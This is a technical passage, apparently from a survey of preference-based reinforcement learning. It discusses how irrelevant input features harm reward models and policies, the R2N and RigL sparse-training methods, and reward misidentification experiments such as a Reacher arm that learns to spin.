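Standard normal numbers may be easy to tell apart from joint angles and speeds, which have different ranges and averages, so Grooten and colleagues designed a harder test. They ran a trained agent for 10,000 steps and made a histogram of each real feature's values. To create an irrelevant feature, the program picks one of these histograms and draws a new value from it at every step. It cycles through the real features until it has created enough irrelevant ones.

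Each copy has the same distribution of values as a real feature but doesn't reproduce how that feature changes over time. For example, a joint angle changes smoothly from one step to the next, while its copy jumps at random. The copies are also independent of one another and of the reward.

Muslimani and colleagues ran this test in Cheetah-run with a noise fraction of 90% and 4,000 comparisons. PEBBLE's final return fell to 94, compared with 263 for standard normal noise and the same number of comparisons. The 94 is imprecise, with a standard error of 51 over five runs. But the area under the learning curve, which varied much less between runs, fell by 61%, so there is little doubt that the copies do more damage than standard normal noise.

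In a linear reward model, neither the average nor the spread of an irrelevant feature should matter much. A constant average cancels out when the model compares two segments of equal length. A feature with ten times the spread gets a tenth of the weight, so the predictions stay the same. Neural networks are more sensitive because their training usually starts with weights of about the same size for every input. An input with large values therefore starts with more influence on the output, and training has to undo that influence.

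Grooten and colleagues varied both the mean and the standard deviation of the noise for agents that learned from the true reward. They used HalfCheetah, a similar running task from MuJoCo Gym, another collection, where returns can be far above 1,000. With 98% noise features, SAC's return was 6,124 when the noise had a mean of 0, 3,744 at a mean of 1, 419 at −2, and −35 at 4. In another experiment, with 90% noise features, SAC's return fell as the standard deviation was raised in steps from 1 to 16.

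Rescaling every input to a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1 would remove most of these differences. Neither study lists this step among its settings, so some of the extra difficulty of imitated features might be easy to avoid.

### SAC with the true reward

Irrelevant features did harm even in the HalfCheetah experiments, which used no preferences. In PEBBLE, the actor and the critic receive the same enlarged observation as the reward model. If the actor gives weight to a random number, its movements become partly random at every step. The critic has to learn which inputs predict future reward from targets that it partly computes itself. SAC with the true reward receives a reward at each of a million steps, while a reward model has only a thousand labels to learn from, so the SAC results show how much damage remains when the reward is known.

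The damage depends heavily on the task. Grooten and colleagues found that SAC could not learn a decent policy for the Gym humanoid when 90% of the features were noise. TD3, a related algorithm, reached a return of 817 on that task, compared with about 4,500 normally without noise. In HalfCheetah, TD3 still reached 9,453 at the same noise fraction. However, the humanoid task had many more noise features. It has 376 original features, so 90% noise means adding 3,384 random ones, compared with 153 in HalfCheetah.

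Fewer irrelevant features can also be enough to do harm. *Bridging State and History Representations* (2024) reports tests that used the true reward and added 16 to 256 distractors, which are irrelevant features drawn from a standard normal distribution. Results were averaged over 12 runs. In Ant, a four-legged walking task, returns fell severely at 128 distractors for all the methods tested, including those that also learned to predict their own future internal state.

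Luo, Ni and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Behavioral Metric Learning*, reached a milder conclusion with a larger set of tests. They trained agents on 20 DeepMind Control tasks, each with ten settings of random noise. Plain SAC was a surprisingly strong baseline, and adding more noise inputs made the tasks only a little harder. The tasks became much harder when a random projection mixed the inputs together, so that the agent could no longer avoid the noise by ignoring particular inputs. Luo and colleagues also found that layer normalization, which rescales the values inside a network, tended to improve returns, so differences in network design may explain part of the disagreement between studies.

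*Discovering What You Can Control* (Liu, Cheng and Bogdan, 2026) reports the largest losses in the same suite. In its experiments, SAC received the true reward, but the observations included up to 100 distractors at three difficulty levels. The table shows average returns over five runs.

| Task | Easy | Medium | Hard | Distractors removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Walker-walk | 857 | 902 | 414 | 785 |
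| Cheetah-run | 508 | 113 | 63 | 472 |
| Reacher-hard | 748 | 12 | 8 | 925 |

In Cheetah-run, SAC lost three quarters of its return at the medium level, a larger share than PEBBLE lost with 154 random numbers. But these distractors were harder to ignore than ENE noise, because some mimicked the statistics of real features and others drifted during the episode and so correlated with the reward. The table shows that irrelevant inputs can greatly reduce a policy's return even when the reward is perfect, but not how much independent random numbers would have reduced it. Small differences in the table mean little, because the walker's returns without distractors had a standard deviation of 128 between runs.

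### How much of the loss is the reward model's

Several results from Muslimani and colleagues suggest that the policy accounts for a large share of the performance loss. They didn't run the cleanest test, which would give the full observation to the reward model and only the real features to the policy, and then the reverse.

SAC was also trained with the true reward in the same five noisy tasks, and the published learning curves show that R2N did about as well as SAC in three of them. Outside Cartpole-swingup, R2N's average return was never much above 460, so SAC must have ended up near that level or lower in at least two tasks, even with the true reward. A perfect reward model would therefore probably not have brought PEBBLE close to 1,000 in those tasks.

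In Cheetah-run with 90% noise, raising the budget from 1,000 to 10,000 comparisons increased PEBBLE's return only from 238 to 277, a smaller gain than expected if the reward model were the only obstacle.

The most direct evidence comes from pruning the inputs of one part of the system at a time. With 1,000 comparisons in the same task, pruning only the actor and critic raised the return to 327, while pruning only the reward model raised it to 265, a gain that could be due to chance. Pruning removes only part of the harm and may work better for one kind of network than the other, so these gains don't measure exactly how much of the loss comes from each part. But they make it unlikely that the return fell from 765 to 238 mainly because there were too few labels to learn the reward.

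## Networks that prune and regrow their input connections

In a linear reward model, an l1 penalty can hold the weights of irrelevant features at zero. Dynamic sparse training is meant to have a similar effect in a neural network. The network trains with only a fraction of its possible connections, and the training program repeatedly removes the weakest ones and adds new ones elsewhere. If the connections become concentrated on the relevant inputs, the irrelevant inputs lose influence, and nobody has to specify in advance which inputs matter. R2N applies this method to reward models learned from preferences.

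### Random and gradient-based regrowth

*Scalable Training of Artificial Neural Networks with Adaptive Sparse Connectivity* (Mocanu et al., 2017) introduced Sparse Evolutionary Training (SET). SET starts with a random selection of connections between two layers. After each pass through the training data, it removes the 30% whose weights are closest to zero and adds the same number at random positions. A new connection in a useless position tends to keep a small weight, so SET later removes it, while a useful one gains a larger weight and stays.

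When Mocanu and colleagues trained a SET network on images of handwritten digits, the input connections gathered at the centre of the image, where the digits are, and pixels at the edges ended up with few or none. The researchers suggested that the number of connections to each input could identify the important features in a dataset.

In *Rigging the Lottery*, Evci, Gale and colleagues (2019) kept SET's removal rule but replaced its random additions. Their method, RigL, computes the gradient of the loss with respect to each absent connection's weight, which measures how fast the loss would change if that weight moved away from zero. RigL then activates the connections with the largest gradients, positive or negative. Each new connection starts with a weight of zero, so it doesn't affect the network's predictions until training changes that weight.

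The removal rule follows from a standard approximation. Setting a weight $\theta_i$ to zero changes the loss by

$$\Delta L_i \approx -\theta_i \frac{\partial L}{\partial \theta_i} + \text{terms of order } \theta_i^2 .$$

Both parts are small when $\theta_i$ is small. A weight that stays small during training has usually had a small gradient too, which makes the first part even smaller.

Evci and colleagues removed 80% of the connections in an image classifier trained on ImageNet, a large set of labelled photographs. Accuracy was 70.6% when the remaining connections stayed fixed, 72.9% with SET and 74.6% with RigL, compared with 76.8% for the full network. They kept every connection in the first layer because removing some hurt accuracy disproportionately. That layer applies the same small filters across the image, so removing one of its connections doesn't disconnect a pixel.

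In a simpler network trained on handwritten digits, each first-layer connection comes from one pixel. Starting with 1% of the first-layer connections, RigL ended with 408 of the 784 pixels still in use and a test error of about 1.5%. The connections again moved towards the centre of the image.

Digit images are an easy test of input selection. The gradient for an input connection is the input's value multiplied by an error signal. Pixels near the edge are black, with a value of zero, in almost every image, so their connections receive almost no gradient. By contrast, a random number that changes at every step produces a gradient on every update, and some of those gradients will be large by chance.

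### Automatic Noise Filtering

Grooten and colleagues applied SET to reinforcement learning with the true reward, in the Extremely Noisy Environment. Their method, Automatic Noise Filtering (ANF), removes 80% of the connections in the input layers of the actor and the critic and leaves the later layers fully connected. Every 1,000 steps, it drops the weakest 5% of the remaining input connections and adds the same number at random.

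With 256 units in the first layer, each input starts with about 51 connections. When random numbers made up 90% of the input features in HalfCheetah, the average count rose for the original features and fell for the random ones. Some of the 17 original features also ended with fewer than 51 connections, which Grooten and colleagues took as a sign that the agent didn't need them.

The gains were largest where the ordinary algorithm had failed. With 90% noise features, ANF raised TD3's return from 817 to 4,968 on the Gym humanoid and from 9,453 to 11,086 in HalfCheetah. ANF also helped when the noise didn't average zero. With 98% noise features and a noise mean of −2, SAC's return in HalfCheetah was 419 without ANF and 5,048 with it. At a mean of 4, neither version did well, returning −35 without ANF and 637 with it.

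Grooten and colleagues conjectured that weights on noise features tend towards zero, and offered a partial proof for a simple case. Suppose a model predicts $w_1x_1 + w_2x_2$, while the true value is $ax_1$. With squared error, the gradient for $w_2$ is

$$(w_1x_1 + w_2x_2 - ax_1)\,x_2 .$$

If $w_1$ is already close to $a$, this is approximately $w_2x_2^2$. Gradient descent then pushes $w_2$ towards zero whether it is positive or negative, and ANF eventually removes the connection.

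The assumption that $w_1$ is close to $a$ is much more likely to hold for an agent trained on a million true rewards than for a reward model trained on a few hundred labels. Early in preference learning, the errors on the relevant features are still large, and over a small set of labels they can correlate by chance with the random values of an irrelevant feature.

### The R2N algorithm

Muslimani and colleagues extended pruning to the reward model and replaced SET with RigL, because that model learns from labels by supervised learning, where RigL had outperformed SET. They describe the resulting method, R2N, as the first preference-based algorithm designed for extremely noisy environments.

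1. At the start, R2N removes a random 80% of the connections between the inputs and the first layer of the reward model.
2. It trains the model on batches of labelled pairs with the usual cross-entropy loss.
3. After every 100 weight updates, it drops the 20% of the remaining input connections whose weights have the smallest absolute values.
4. It activates the same number of absent input connections, choosing those with the largest gradients, and starts them at zero.
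5. It returns to step 2 and keeps going until reward training ends, halfway through the run. After that, the reward model's connections no longer move.

The actor and critic follow the same procedure on ANF's slower schedule of 5% every 1,000 steps. Muslimani and colleagues took the 80% setting from ANF and chose the reward model's update interval and drop fraction by searching over five intervals and three fractions.

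In Cheetah-run with 90% noise, the 171 observation features have 21,888 possible connections to a first layer of 128 units. If connections are removed evenly across all inputs, R2N keeps about 4,378 of them and prunes and regrows about 876 at each update.

### One update on a small network

For example, a reward model with ten inputs and one layer of five hidden units has 50 possible input connections. Inputs $r_1$ and $r_2$ are relevant, and $n_1$ to $n_8$ are random numbers. R2N keeps ten of the connections and replaces two of them at each update.

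Suppose that each input starts with one connection. After 100 training steps, the weights are:

| Connection | Weight | Connection | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| $r_1 \to h_1$ | 0.060 | $n_4 \to h_5$ | −0.009 |
| $r_2 \to h_3$ | −0.050 | $n_5 \to h_3$ | 0.003 |
| $n_1 \to h_2$ | 0.012 | $n_6 \to h_2$ | 0.013 |
| $n_2 \to h_1$ | −0.004 | $n_7 \to h_4$ | 0.007 |
| $n_3 \to h_4$ | 0.016 | $n_8 \to h_5$ | 0.017 |

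The two weights closest to zero belong to $n_5$ and $n_2$, so R2N drops those connections.

To choose replacements, it needs the gradient for every absent connection. Let $v_j$ be the weight from hidden unit $j$ to the output, and let $\Delta_i$ again be the total of input $i$ over $\sigma^1$ minus its total over $\sigma^0$. If all hidden units are in the linear part of their range, the gradient from one comparison is

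$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial w_{ij}} = (P-y)\,v_j\,\Delta_i .$$

Suppose the batch contains four comparisons. The teacher prefers $\sigma^1$ in each, and the model gives that choice a probability of 0.6, so $P-y$ is −0.4 every time.

| Input | $\Delta$ in the four comparisons | Average | Average times −0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| $r_1$ | 6, 4, 7, 3 | 5 | −2.0 |
| $r_2$ | −3, −5, −2, −6 | −4 | 1.6 |
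| $n_6$ | 9, −2, 4, −3 | 2 | −0.8 |
| $n_1$ | 8, −7, 5, −6 | 0 | 0 |

The individual differences for $n_6$ and $n_1$ are as large as those for the relevant inputs, but their signs vary, so they partly or fully cancel. Let $n_6$ have the largest average of all the random numbers, and let the output weights of $h_1$ to $h_5$ be 0.9, 0.5, 0.8, 0.3 and 0.4. The largest gradient for an absent connection is then 2.0 × 0.8 = 1.6, for $r_1 \to h_3$. The next largest is 1.6 × 0.9 = 1.44, for $r_2 \to h_1$. The best candidate from a random number, $n_6 \to h_1$, has a gradient of 0.72.

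R2N activates the first two, and the number of connections from relevant inputs rises from two to four. Further training makes the weight of $r_1 \to h_3$ positive and the weight of $r_2 \to h_1$ negative. If later comparisons are consistent with these signs, both weights grow large enough in magnitude to survive the next removal.

SET would have dropped the same two connections but chosen their replacements at random. Only eight of the 42 absent connections start at a relevant input, so both replacements would start at irrelevant inputs 65% of the time. SET would need more rounds to reach the same arrangement.

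### Limits of the selection rule

The random numbers in this example happened to favour neither side very consistently. Over four comparisons, a random number has a one in eight chance of favouring the same side every time. With eight random numbers, the chance that at least one does so is about 66%, and its gradient could then exceed that of a relevant input.

R2N uses batches of up to 128 comparisons, which reduces this risk but doesn't remove it. Among 154 random numbers, the most extreme one will typically agree or disagree with the teacher in about 80 of 128 comparisons. A weakly relevant feature that agrees 60% of the time would agree in about 77. RigL picks the inputs with the largest gradients, so it will sometimes pick the random number instead.

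Later batches can correct such a mistake if the pattern occurred in only one batch. Training updates then push the new weight in conflicting directions, so it stays small and is soon pruned. If the pattern runs through all the labels collected so far, training keeps strengthening the connection, and only new labels can weaken it. A network that prunes its inputs therefore still needs enough comparisons.

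An input's scale also affects both rules. An input with ten times the spread produces chance gradients ten times as large, which makes RigL more likely to connect it. A relevant input with a large spread needs only a small weight, so the removal rule may disconnect it. Standardizing the inputs would prevent both problems.

Finally, R2N keeps a fixed number of connections, so at 80% sparsity it cannot exclude every noise feature when 90% of the features are noise. In Cheetah-run, the actor keeps 20% of its input connections, but the 17 original features make up only 10% of its inputs. Even if all 17 were connected to every first-layer unit, about half of the connections it keeps would still come from noise features.

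The actual shift was probably much smaller. *Dynamic Sparsity for Robust Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Muslimani, Grooten and colleagues) plots the average number of reward-model connections per feature in Cheetah-run. Relevant features quickly came to have more connections than the random numbers. The chart's scale is marked from 50 to 100, which suggests that a relevant feature had at most about twice as many. At that ratio, the 154 random numbers would still have 82% of the observation's connections, down from 90% at the start. These counts don't measure influence directly, because connections with tiny weights count as much as strong ones.

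### Gains over PEBBLE, SURF and RUNE

Muslimani and colleagues added R2N to PEBBLE, SURF and RUNE and tested them on the five noisy DeepMind Control tasks. The table shows average final returns over 14 runs, with the gain from adding R2N in brackets.

| Task | PEBBLE with R2N | SURF with R2N | RUNE with R2N |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cartpole-swingup | 717 (+56) | 735 (+54) | 732 (+57) |
| Walker-walk | 455 (+114) | 411 (+128) | 463 (+124) |
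| Cheetah-run | 405 (+167) | 406 (+145) | 411 (+209) |
| Quadruped-walk | 309 (+124) | 275 (+78) | 266 (+76) |
| Humanoid-stand | 128 (+122) | 75 (+69) | 141 (+135) |

R2N improved both the average final return and the average area under the learning curve in all 15 pairings, and every gain was statistically significant. Each average covers 14 runs, so this is strong evidence that R2N helps in these tasks when the added features are independent random numbers.

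The percentage gains are less informative. For PEBBLE, they are 9% in Cartpole-swingup, 70% in Cheetah-run and 1,943% in Humanoid-stand, where the figure is so large because PEBBLE's return was only about 6. In points, the humanoid improved about as much as the quadruped, and its improved return of 128 out of 1,000 is still poor.

A separate series in Cheetah-run varied the noise fraction, with 1,000 comparisons and five runs per setting.

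| Noise fraction | PEBBLE | PEBBLE with R2N | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 765 | 710 | −56 |
| 20% | 737 | 757 | +20 |
| 50% | 678 | 737 | +59 |
| 70% | 474 | 598 | +124 |
| 90% | 238 | 385 | +147 |
| 95% | 109 | 280 | +171 |

The benefit grows steadily with the amount of noise, as expected if R2N works by reducing the influence of irrelevant inputs. But R2N recovers only part of the return that PEBBLE loses to noise. At 90% noise, PEBBLE's return is 527 points lower than without noise, and R2N recovers 147 of those points, or 28%. At 70% noise, R2N recovers 43% of the loss.

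Without irrelevant features, R2N seems to do some harm in one task, which has 17 original features. Muslimani and colleagues tested only whether R2N was better, which gave a p-value of 0.975 for the final return. The same test in the opposite direction would give 0.025. Pruning leaves each first-layer unit with about three or four of the 17 features, and without noise this removes useful information and no distraction. In the other noise-free tasks they tried, R2N did about as well as PEBBLE or slightly worse, except in Humanoid-stand, where it did better. Part of R2N's gain in the noisy version of Humanoid-stand may therefore not come from filtering.

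### How much depends on moving the connections

R2N makes the input layers sparse and also moves their connections. To separate these effects, Muslimani and colleagues also combined PEBBLE with SET and with static sparsity, which removes a random 80% of the input connections at the start and never changes the rest. Both versions made the reward model, actor and critic sparse. The averages below are over five runs, except those for plain PEBBLE, which are over the 14 runs in the main comparison.

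| Task | PEBBLE | Static sparsity | SET | R2N |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cartpole-swingup | 660 | 738 | 729 | 730 |
| Walker-walk | 341 | 368 | 329 | 435 |
| Cheetah-run | 238 | 377 | 404 | 385 |
| Quadruped-walk | 185 | 284 | 246 | 356 |
| Humanoid-stand | 6 | 81 | 44 | 155 |

Static sparsity accounts for most of the improvement in two tasks. In Cheetah-run, it improves on PEBBLE by 139 points, compared with 147 for R2N. SET has the highest average in that task, but its lead over R2N is small enough to be due to chance. In Cartpole-swingup, static sparsity has a slightly higher average than R2N.

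R2N's clearest advantage is in Humanoid-stand, where it beats both alternatives in final return and learning speed. In Walker-walk, its final return is significantly higher than SET's but not significantly higher than static sparsity's. Its Quadruped-walk average has a standard error of 73, and its 14-run average was 309, much closer to static sparsity's 284.

Muslimani and colleagues made a more modest claim about this comparison in the first version of the R2N paper, from 2024, where they called the improvement over static sparsity in Cheetah-run and Walker-walk marginal. Their later results support the claim that moving the connections helps in some tasks, but not that it explains most of R2N's gains in every task.

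The benefit of static sparsity is harder to explain, since it removes relevant and irrelevant connections at the same rate. It may help by giving units different mixtures of inputs. In the Cheetah-run actor, a first-layer unit receives 3.4 of the 17 original features on average, but by chance about 39 of the 1,024 units will receive seven or more and about 23 will receive none. Later layers can rely on the better-connected units. In an ordinary network, every unit starts with every input, so none starts out better connected. Another possible explanation is that sparse layers have fewer weights that can fit chance patterns. The experiments don't distinguish between these explanations.

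In Grooten and colleagues' experiments with the true reward, moving the connections mattered more. On the Gym humanoid with 90% noise features, static sparsity beat the ordinary network, and ANF did significantly better still. That task has 3,384 noise features, so a random selection of connections contains far more useless ones in total, and training is long enough for ANF to replace them over many rounds.

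### Pruning the reward model or the policy

R2N's main novelty is its sparse reward model, but most of its gain in Cheetah-run depends on the policy networks. Muslimani and colleagues found this by pruning the reward model and the policy networks separately, with 90% noise and 1,000 comparisons.

| Networks pruned | Final return | Area under the learning curve |
|---|---|---|
| None (PEBBLE) | 238 | 26,507 |
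| Reward model only | 265 | 28,643 |
| Actor and critic only | 327 | 33,159 |
| All (R2N) | 385 | 45,056 |

Making only the reward model sparse adds 27 points to the final return, which could be chance. When the actor and critic are already sparse, making the reward model sparse too adds another 58 points, a statistically significant difference. A sparse reward model therefore seems to help mainly when the policy can make use of the better reward.

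The area under the learning curve supports this more clearly. The two separate gains add up to 8,788, but pruning everything gains 18,549, and the difference is about 2.6 times its standard error. For the final return, the difference is only 30 points and could easily be due to chance.

In Walker-walk, pruning all the networks also worked better than pruning either part alone. Neither experiment tests whether the reward model needs this particular kind of pruning. A sparse actor and critic with an l1-penalized reward model might do just as well.

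### Comparison with l1 regularization and DropConnect

Muslimani and colleagues tested an l1 penalty and DropConnect, but only with an ordinary actor and critic. DropConnect sets a random selection of weights to zero each time the network makes a prediction. Those weights return for later predictions, so the method discourages reliance on any single connection but does not select features.

| Task | PEBBLE | l1 penalty | DropConnect | R2N |
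|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cartpole-swingup | 660 | 690 | 720 | 730 |
| Walker-walk | 341 | 340 | 253 | 435 |
| Cheetah-run | 238 | 240 | 219 | 385 |
| Quadruped-walk | 185 | 218 | 208 | 356 |
| Humanoid-stand | 6 | 8 | 8 | 155 |

Outside Cartpole-swingup, neither method clearly improved on PEBBLE. R2N learned significantly faster than both in four of the five tasks, measured by area under the learning curve, but its final return was significantly higher than the l1 penalty's only in Cheetah-run and Humanoid-stand.

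R2N also prunes the actor and critic, so comparing it with the l1 penalty isn't a fair test of the reward models. The closest comparison uses the version of R2N that prunes only the reward model. In Cheetah-run, that version scored 265 and the l1 penalty scored 240, a difference about as large as its standard error. Most of R2N's 145-point lead over the l1 penalty must therefore come from also pruning the actor and critic.

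The l1 penalty may also have had the wrong strength. In the linear theory, the best strength falls with more comparisons, but Muslimani and colleagues list a single value, 0.01, for budgets from 400 to 10,000. They report searching over settings for R2N but not for the penalty. Their optimizer, Adam, also rarely leaves a weight at exactly zero under an l1 penalty, so many connections to random numbers probably remained. These results show that adding this penalty to PEBBLE's reward model wasn't enough, but they are weak evidence about how well a tuned penalty on all the networks would work.

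### Results with imitated features

Results were mixed with the harder noise, which copies the value distributions of real features. In Cheetah-run with 90% noise and 4,000 comparisons, R2N reached a return of 220, compared with 94 for PEBBLE. With standard normal noise and the same budget, R2N reached 434, so the imitated features cut its return roughly in half. R2N still outperformed PEBBLE with 10,000 comparisons.

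The evidence for the difference in final return is weaker than the published p-value of 0.001 suggests. The published standard errors, 26 for R2N and 51 for PEBBLE, imply a p-value of about 0.035. The results for area under the learning curve don't have this discrepancy, and they show a 59% advantage for R2N, with a p-value of 0.004.

In Walker-walk with imitated features, R2N did no better than PEBBLE at either 4,000 or 10,000 comparisons. One reason could be that RigL depends on input scale, since copies of features with a wide spread produce large gradients whether or not they matter. SET adds connections at random, which would avoid that problem, but Muslimani and colleagues compared R2N only with PEBBLE in this test. They have released their code, so other researchers could check this explanation by running SET, static sparsity and standardized inputs on the same noise.

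## Irrelevant features that correlate with the reward

The random numbers in the R2N experiments are unrelated to the reward, so their chance correlations with the labels weaken as comparisons accumulate. An irrelevant feature that correlates with the reward does a different kind of harm, because it helps predict the labels. Its gradient points the same way in most comparisons, as a relevant feature's does, so R2N would tend to keep it connected.

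In the toy room, suppose the reward model has learned to predict reward as the average of tidiness and silence. The two rise together by about the same amount in the training and held-out clips, so the model ranks the clips almost exactly as the true reward would. But if the robot drives the children out, silence might rise by 10 points while tidiness falls by 5. The predicted reward then rises by 2.5, although the true reward, which is tidiness alone, falls by 5.

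If the true reward is linear, enough comparisons will bring the weight on silence close to zero, unless the correlation is perfect. But a correlation $\rho$ between two features multiplies the error variance of their weights by roughly $1/(1-\rho^2)$. At $\rho = 0.95$ this factor is about 10, so estimating the weights equally well takes about ten times as many comparisons. A neural network that hasn't learned the true reward function may also keep relying on the correlated feature, because the feature helps predict the part of the reward that the network hasn't learned.

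### A test for reward misidentification

In Tien and colleagues' causal diagram, relevant and irrelevant features can correlate because they share a cause or because of how the learner collected its clips. A second version of the diagram adds features $u$ that affect the true reward but are missing from the reward model's inputs.

Tien and colleagues call it reward misidentification when a reward model predicts held-out preferences well but a policy trained on it behaves badly. They test for it in three steps.

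1. They measure accuracy on held-out pairs. High accuracy rules out ordinary overfitting.
2. They train a policy on the learned reward and measure its true return.
3. They compare the predicted return of this policy with that of a policy trained on the true reward. If the reward model scores the bad policy higher, the reward model is at fault. If it scores the good policy higher, the reinforcement learning algorithm has failed to find behaviour that the reward model would have rated well.

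### High test accuracy and failed policies

Tien and colleagues ran their main experiments on three simulated tasks. In Reacher, a two-jointed arm has to move its tip to a target. In Feeding, a robot brings food to a person's mouth with a spoon, and in Itch Scratching it scratches a spot on a person's arm. To get varied behaviour, they replaced between 0% and 100% of an expert policy's actions with random ones. A perfect simulated teacher labelled 52,326 pairs of trajectories. The results are averages over three training runs.

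| Task | Test accuracy | Success, learned reward | Success, true reward | Predicted return of the two policies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reacher | 96.6% | 10.0% | 82.7% | 45.0 and 3.4 |
| Feeding | 97.6% | 60.3% | 99.0% | 277 and 124 |
| Itch Scratching | 92.8% | 1.3% | 97.0% | 16.6 and 10.3 |

In every task, the reward model predicted a higher return for the worse policy, so these are failures of the reward model. In Cheetah-run with added random numbers, by contrast, much of the loss came from the policy networks.

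The high test accuracy is less impressive than it looks. If the six levels of randomness were equally common, about 84% of the pairs compared trajectories from different levels, and a reward model could get most of those right by recognizing jerky, random movement. The labels also contain less information than their number implies, because they cover every possible pair of only 324 trajectories. A perfect teacher's answers are equivalent to a ranking of those trajectories, which contains at most about 2,240 bits.

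Tien and colleagues repeated the experiment with smaller datasets. Each cell gives test accuracy, then success.

| Task | 780 comparisons | 7,140 comparisons | 52,326 comparisons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reacher | 93.9%, 4.0% | 96.2%, 5.3% | 96.6%, 10.0% |
| Feeding | 89.1%, 5.7% | 96.0%, 43.7% | 97.6%, 60.3% |
| Itch Scratching | 86.9%, 0.0% | 91.8%, 0.3% | 92.8%, 1.3% |

More comparisons clearly helped in Feeding, where an even larger dataset might have raised success further. In Reacher, the true return fell from −11.9 to −42.7 between the two larger datasets, although accuracy and success both rose slightly.

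Two other tasks limit the conclusions that can be drawn about irrelevant features. In Lunar Lander, only one of the reward model's nine inputs was irrelevant, but the policies still crashed badly, with an average true return of −747 for the largest dataset, compared with 179 for a policy trained on the true reward. Reward misidentification therefore doesn't require many irrelevant features. In HalfCheetah, the reward model failed the test only with 780 comparisons. With 52,326, it predicted a return of 816 for the good policy and only 191 for the policy trained on its rewards, so the poor result was a failure of reinforcement learning. The true reward in HalfCheetah is probably easy to learn because it depends almost entirely on forward speed, which is one of the inputs.

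### How the Reacher arm learned to spin

The Reacher policy folded the arm and spun it as fast as possible. The reward model correctly scored a folded arm below an arm that reached the target, but scored a folded, spinning arm far above both.

To find out why, Tien and colleagues computed the gradient of the predicted reward with respect to each input at each time step, which shows how much the prediction would change if that input rose slightly. They took this method, called gradient saliency, from *Understanding Learned Reward Functions* (Michaud, Gleave and Russell, 2020), which had reported a similar problem in a small gridworld. The learned reward in that study closely matched the true one in its training environment, but in a changed environment it would have sent the agent to an object that destroys the goal.

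In Reacher, the learned reward's gradient with respect to the joints' angular velocities was slightly positive. High velocity and high reward occurred together slightly more often than chance in the training data, and the reward model learned this weak correlation. The error had little effect on the training data, where velocities were moderate, but the policy could reach much higher velocities. For example, if each unit of velocity adds 0.01 to the predicted reward, a velocity of 5 adds 0.05 per step, while a velocity of 100 adds 1.

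The reward model had other errors that made spinning attractive. It rewarded moving the tip away from the target along one axis. It also penalized torque at one joint but rewarded it at the other, although the true reward penalizes both.

### Removing irrelevant features by hand

Eight of the 13 inputs to the Reacher reward model are irrelevant: the sines and cosines of the two joint angles, the target's coordinates and the two angular velocities. Removing all eight greatly improved the policy. Performance fell almost linearly with the number of irrelevant features that Tien and colleagues left in. Removing the features improved test accuracy only slightly, so test accuracy would not have shown how much they harmed the policy.

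Removing irrelevant inputs didn't help in Feeding, although the task has 21 of them, because the main error there involves a relevant feature. The true reward depends on the distance between spoon and mouth, but the reward model receives the difference in their positions along each axis. In almost all training trajectories, the spoon approached from the front, so the signed difference predicted success as well as the distance did. The reward model learned the signed difference, and the policy moved the spoon past the mouth and behind the person's head. Correcting this error would require comparisons that include a spoon behind the head, because choosing the right inputs doesn't ensure that the model learns the right function of them.

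Removing features by hand also requires someone to know which ones matter, and leaving out a relevant feature can be worse than keeping irrelevant ones. Tien and colleagues hid the information about the food from the Feeding reward model. The resulting policy brought the spoon close to the mouth but spilled the food, and succeeded in 4% of trials, compared with 97% when the reward model could observe everything. A policy trained on the true reward succeeded in 99% of trials without observing the food, so only the reward model needed that information. The 97% is well above the 60% in the main experiment, so the size of this effect probably depends on details of the training.

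In Itch Scratching, adding an input that indicates whether the robot has just made a successful scratch helped. Removing irrelevant features, adding data and enlarging the network all failed to produce a working policy. The reward model's inputs already included the positions and forces needed to detect a successful scratch, but detection depends on several of them at once. Tien and colleagues suspect that the network instead learned simpler correlations that hold throughout a trajectory.

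### Tasks with a built-in correlation

The correlations in these tasks arose by accident, but Hwang, Korkmaz and colleagues (2026) created one deliberately in *Causally Robust Reward Learning from Reason-Augmented Preference Feedback*. A simulated robot arm had to handle the larger of two cubes, and in each training task the larger cube always had the same colour. Trained on 1,000 comparisons, the reward model for picking up the cube was right on 98% of held-out pairs. When Hwang and colleagues swapped the colours, its accuracy fell to 54%. A model that used only colour would have fallen to nearly 0%, so this one probably relied on both colour and size.

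The damage varied a lot between tasks. Accuracy fell from 100% to 83% for placing the cube and to 87% for pulling it, but only to 99% for pushing it. A perfect correlation in the training data therefore doesn't always make the reward model depend on the wrong feature. Increasing the number of comparisons from 200 to 2,000 per task barely helped ordinary reward models, since the additional pairs had the same correlation. Giving the model the reason for each preference helped more.

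*Exploring and Addressing Reward Confusion in Offline Preference Learning* (Chen, Toyer and Shkurti, 2024) uses a set of small gridworld tasks for the same purpose. In some of them, the agent has to walk to a goal while carrying a glass of water, which ripples when the agent moves and settles when it stops. Still water is a good predictor of success when the agent walks straight to the goal and stops there, but a policy can also get still water by stopping anywhere else. Stopping elsewhere combines familiar feature values in a new way, without pushing any feature to an extreme value.

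In the simplest task, ordinary preference learning reached an average return of 12.9, with a standard deviation of 8.2 over five runs. Chen and colleagues traced most of the variation to how often the reward model learned the wrong goal. Their method, IMPEC, selects the trajectories that should most reduce uncertainty about the reward model and inserts each one into a single ranking. It reached 18.1 with a standard deviation of 2.2, although they describe the statistical evidence for its advantage as not particularly strong. If IMPEC works, the choice of trajectories probably matters, because Tien and colleagues also had a complete ranking of their trajectories and their reward models still failed.

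### Label errors that test accuracy does not reveal

Tien and colleagues also trained reward models on labels from B-Pref's imperfect simulated teachers (stochastic, mistaken, short-sighted and skipping), with the short-sighted one made milder ($\gamma = 0.99$). The resulting policies were much worse, but the reward models' test accuracy stayed high. With the stochastic and skipping teachers, it was at least as high as with the perfect teacher. Some reward models with 99.5% validation accuracy led to worse policies than models with 98.5% accuracy trained on less data.

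The stochastic teacher mislabelled only 2.7% to 2.9% of the pairs. Its errors fall mostly on pairs with similar true returns, which the reward model needs in order to learn to tell a good trajectory from a slightly better one. A test set full of easy pairs hardly measures this damage. The skipping teacher never compares two bad trajectories, so the reward model learns less about which bad behaviour is worse, which may be why policies trained with this teacher fail. In one set of runs, more data from the stochastic teacher made the policy worse, even though the share of wrong labels hardly changed. In Feeding, label errors did the most damage when there were also irrelevant features.

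### Comparing rewards on and off the training data

Comparing the learned reward directly with the true one shows why test accuracy can mislead. EPIC distance measures how far apart two reward functions are on a chosen set of behaviour, after discounting differences that don't affect which policy is best. It is based on the correlation $\rho$ between the adjusted rewards:

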